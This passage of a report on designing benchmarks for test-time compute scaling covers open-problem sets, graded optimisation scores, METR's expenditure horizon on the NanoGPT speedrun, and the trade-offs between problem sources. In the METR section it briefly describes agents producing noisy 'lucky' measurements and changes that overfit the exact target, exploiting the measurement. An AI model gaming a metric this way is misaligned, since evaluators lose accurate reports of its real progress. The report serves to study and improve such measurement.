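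The set had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026, each with its own checking program. Most open questions don't fit this format, because answering them requires a proof about infinitely many cases. The checking programs are also hard to get right. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

For some problems, the object may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the set is unsolvable in the required form. On that estimate, a perfect solver would score somewhere between 60% and 90%. If a scaling curve flattened at 60%, it would be impossible to tell whether the model had reached its limit or had solved every solvable problem.

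The test budget may also be too small to show what models can do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a limit of one million output tokens per run, with four runs per problem. In a small test by McFadyen and colleagues, models solved more ordinary FrontierMath problems with ten times as many tokens, so a failure at one million is weak evidence that models cannot solve an open problem.

FrontierMath Erdős uses formal proofs instead of objects. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from 652 problems that were open in August 2026. A model has to either prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair test. A program checks the whole proof from scratch.

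Checking proofs in Lean is the most reliable of these methods, but it adds work unrelated to finding the idea. A model may have a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on theorems that Lean's library does not yet contain. The score may then understate the model's mathematical ability.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none, so scores were close to the minimum. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That total includes solutions from official runs, from Epoch AI's own attempts with larger budgets and from elsewhere, so it doesn't show how much a larger budget alone would have added.

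### How long the open problems will last

Open problems are being used up quickly. In early December 2026, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 open problems in mathematics that papers mention most often had been resolved in the previous six months. The total was 32, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem on any such list.

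If the remaining problems were solved at the same rate, 46 of the original 100 would be left after another six months and 31 after a year. The rate could fall because the easier problems were solved first, or rise because models keep improving. Either way, a benchmark made of famous open problems might last only a year or two, no longer than many ordinary benchmarks.

Less famous open problems are still plentiful. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. More than 3,600 problems were left over. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. With a larger budget, the model might well solve some of the leftover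 problems.

Turning a leftover problem into a good test still takes expert work. Bloom often had to work out what Erdős meant because the original statements were ambiguous (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list. A model could therefore find an old solution to a problem listed as open, and the evaluator would mistake it for a new one.

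Bloom also warns that Erdős problems vary hugely in difficulty. AI systems solved many obscure ones with small changes to known methods. A set of open problems may therefore mix quite easy problems with ones that no current method can solve, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. That makes it hard to place enough problems in each range of compute.

Solved problems can still be useful for studying models trained before the solutions appeared. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested by the end of October was June 2026, before any of the 17 solutions. Evaluators could run those models at many compute budgets on problems known to be solvable, whose solutions cannot have leaked through training. The set would be small, and because it would contain only solved problems, it would probably overstate how much extra compute helps on open problems in general.

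### Scores that continue after a pass

Some tasks measure how good an answer is, for example by how fast a program runs or how tightly shapes are packed. A pass/fail score doesn't show how far an answer exceeds the passing standard. In a Terminal-Bench example from Dong and colleagues, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the query's running time but records only whether it meets a threshold.

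They propose a graded score. Let *J* be the measured quantity, with larger values better, *J*₀ a simple baseline and *J*₁ the result of a human or expert. An answer that passes the correctness checks scores

$$s=\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_0)}{\log(J_1/J_0)}\right)\right).$$

The baseline scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The logarithm makes equal ratios count equally, so doubling the speed adds the same amount to the score wherever it happens. The limit of 3 stops one unusual task from dominating the average.

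The table shows a hypothetical agent on a task where the expert made a program four times as fast.

| Relative compute | Speed-up | Pass/fail score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 times | 1 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 12 times | 1 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 30 times | 1 | 2.45 |

The pass/fail curve is flat from the second row on, although the agent keeps improving. The graded score keeps rising, up to a 64-fold speed-up. One graded task can therefore cover several ranges of compute that would otherwise each need separate problems.

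Dong and colleagues tested the idea on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. Nearly half of the AI runs beat the median human. The researchers scored the same runs in different ways and counted how many groups they could statistically tell apart among the top ten models. They did this for models released after 2025, then checked whether each scoring method also worked for earlier models.

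| Score | Distinct groups in the top ten, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail against the median human | 1 | 9% |
| Pass/fail against the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score with a limit of 3 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark helped to separate the new models but left most of the earlier ones at or near the lowest score. The graded score separated the models in both groups. This is good evidence that a test can appear saturated because of its scoring, even when models can still improve on its tasks.

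There is weaker support for the broader claim that much of the saturation in agent benchmarks comes from how performance is measured. ALE-Bench already had a graded score, and Dong and colleagues made it saturate by converting that score to pass/fail. On AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, the graded score separated three groups instead of two. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests whose pass/fail score had not saturated, the graded score separated fewer groups than pass/fail did.

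Many benchmarks also have no suitable quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found a measured quantity in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled. A software repair usually works or doesn't, so evaluators would have to replace the task, for instance by asking for a faster program rather than a corrected one.

When a task's tests already measure a quantity, reporting it can be cheap. Dong and colleagues changed 13 Terminal-Bench tasks so that the tests printed their measurements, then ran four models three times on each task for about $115 in total. Three of the models tied on pass/fail. On one task, these three passed every run, but one of them, Claude Opus 5, typically produced a program 10.9 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Three runs per task were too few for a firm overall ranking.

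Graded tests of this kind have no fixed top score, but each task may still have an unknown limit. Shapes, for example, can be packed only so tightly, and if nobody knows the best possible packing, a flat curve could mean that the agent has almost found it.

### METR's expenditure horizon

For tasks where people and agents can both keep improving, METR (2026) proposes comparing them at equal cost. Agents often make quick gains and then slow down, while people start slowly but continue to find improvements. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people. If *s*_A(*x*) and *s*_H(*x*) are the scores that the agent and people reach after spending *x* dollars, it is

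$$\sup\{x\ge 0: s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}.$$

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of the work behind each record.

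METR then had six models start from a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. Two made no real progress and had a horizon of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, having made training about 1.3% faster by the time it had spent $3,300.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
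|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The two models also swap places in the first row. The $14,400 figure exceeds the runs' planned budget, so it depends on the assumption that the agent would keep its lead without further spending.

The experiment also shows how noise can create a false scaling curve. Training times vary from run to run, and an agent that tries many versions will eventually get a lucky measurement. The raw scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose as they spent more, but METR found no improvement when it remeasured their final programs.

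If many programs are equally good and their measurements are normally distributed, the best of 10 will on average look 1.5 standard deviations better than typical, the best of 100 will look 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 better. Luck alone therefore produces a nearly straight line when the number of programs is plotted on a logarithmic axis. To deal with this, METR did at least 40 re-runs of every solution reported as progress.

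Some real gains were of little use outside the contest. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected changes that relied too heavily on the exact target. A score without a maximum gives a model more room both to show progress and to exploit the measurement.

The horizon reaches its upper limit if agents do better than people at every budget, because the curves then never cross and the measure has no finite value. In its note on measures, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score instead, which still works in that case. The published results do not show how close agents are to this point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR's July test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and still stronger models have appeared since.

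### Epoch AI's four properties

The tasks in classic reasoning benchmarks are text-only, short enough for experts to finish within hours, easy to grade and within human experts' abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI proposed giving up at least one of these properties. Giving up each one affects a scaling curve differently.

**Images.** Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first showed each part. The best models scored around 40%. Such tests are easy to make, but more reasoning may help little if the model has misread the picture, as Kelly and colleagues found. Models may also soon reach the top score on these tests. Epoch AI gave ARC-AGI as another example, and by November a model had scored 100% on its newest version under one official setup.

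Epoch AI suggests longer tasks, such as sequences of strategy games and large software projects like writing a compiler as good as the ones people use. These tasks are well suited to studying large budgets because no model can finish them in a few tokens, but they are also the most expensive to run repeatedly. A rebuilt program can be checked against the existing one, so no expert has to write a new answer.

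For answers that are hard to grade, Epoch AI proposes using contests and reviews that people already run, for example by submitting AI work to academic conferences or writing competitions. This covers important abilities that automatic tests miss, but the results are slow and somewhat subjective. Measuring test-time scaling this way would also mean submitting versions of the same paper produced with different compute budgets, which few conferences would welcome.

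**Tasks beyond human ability** include open problems and optimisation tasks, which evaluators can often still grade automatically. For measuring test-time compute, human solvability is probably the most useful property for a benchmark to give up. However, doing so favours problems where a model can measure its own progress. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that gains on such problems continue long after gains on harder-to-check work have levelled off. A steadily rising curve on a speed contest would then be weak evidence of progress in legal advice or scientific judgment.

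### Choosing a source of problems

The table compares the routes. The last column rates each one for measuring gains from extra compute in the best current models, and several are still good enough for testing smaller models.

| Route | Number | Range of difficulty | Reliability of checking | Leak risk | Main cost | Fitness for a scaling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert authors | Dozens to thousands | Up to what experts can solve | Mixed without a careful audit | Grows with use | Writing and review | Fair, but little room left at the top |
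| New competition exams | Usually a few dozen a year at most | Set for human entrants | High | Low at first | Very low | Poor, with too few hard problems |
| Generators | Unlimited | Adjustable, but narrow | Very high | Low for answers, higher for methods | Designing the generator | Good for long chains of known steps |
| Problems written by models | Potentially thousands | Uncertain | Depends on a separate check | Low at first | Human review | Fair if a program can check answers |
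| Open problems | 50 to several thousand | Unknown until someone solves them | Very high in Lean, lower with special programs | Low until a solution appears | Precise statements and long runs | Good for very large budgets, with a risk of hitting the floor |
| Graded optimisation | Dozens to hundreds of tasks | Wide within each task | High after repeated measurement | Grows as people publish better solutions | Experiments and re-runs | Very good, for this kind of work |
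| Work judged by people | About ten to hundreds | Very wide | Subjective | Low for private work | New judging at every budget | Poor |

A mixed test could use generated problems for small compute budgets, long tasks for medium ones and open problems for the largest, but its scores would measure different abilities at different budgets. If scores levelled off where the open problems began, the cause could be the change of subject rather than the extra difficulty. Graded tasks avoid this problem because the same task covers every budget.

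New problems, whatever their source, also make old results harder to compare. Dong and colleagues examined 57 announcements of leading models and found that only about a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same company's previous model. They then treated the easier half of ALE-Bench as an old test and the harder half as its replacement. Re-running three older models on the new half linked the two scales almost as accurately as re-running all of them, with a loss of 1 to 3 points. Evaluators who replace a saturated test can therefore keep its results comparable with new ones by re-running a few older models, provided those models are still available.
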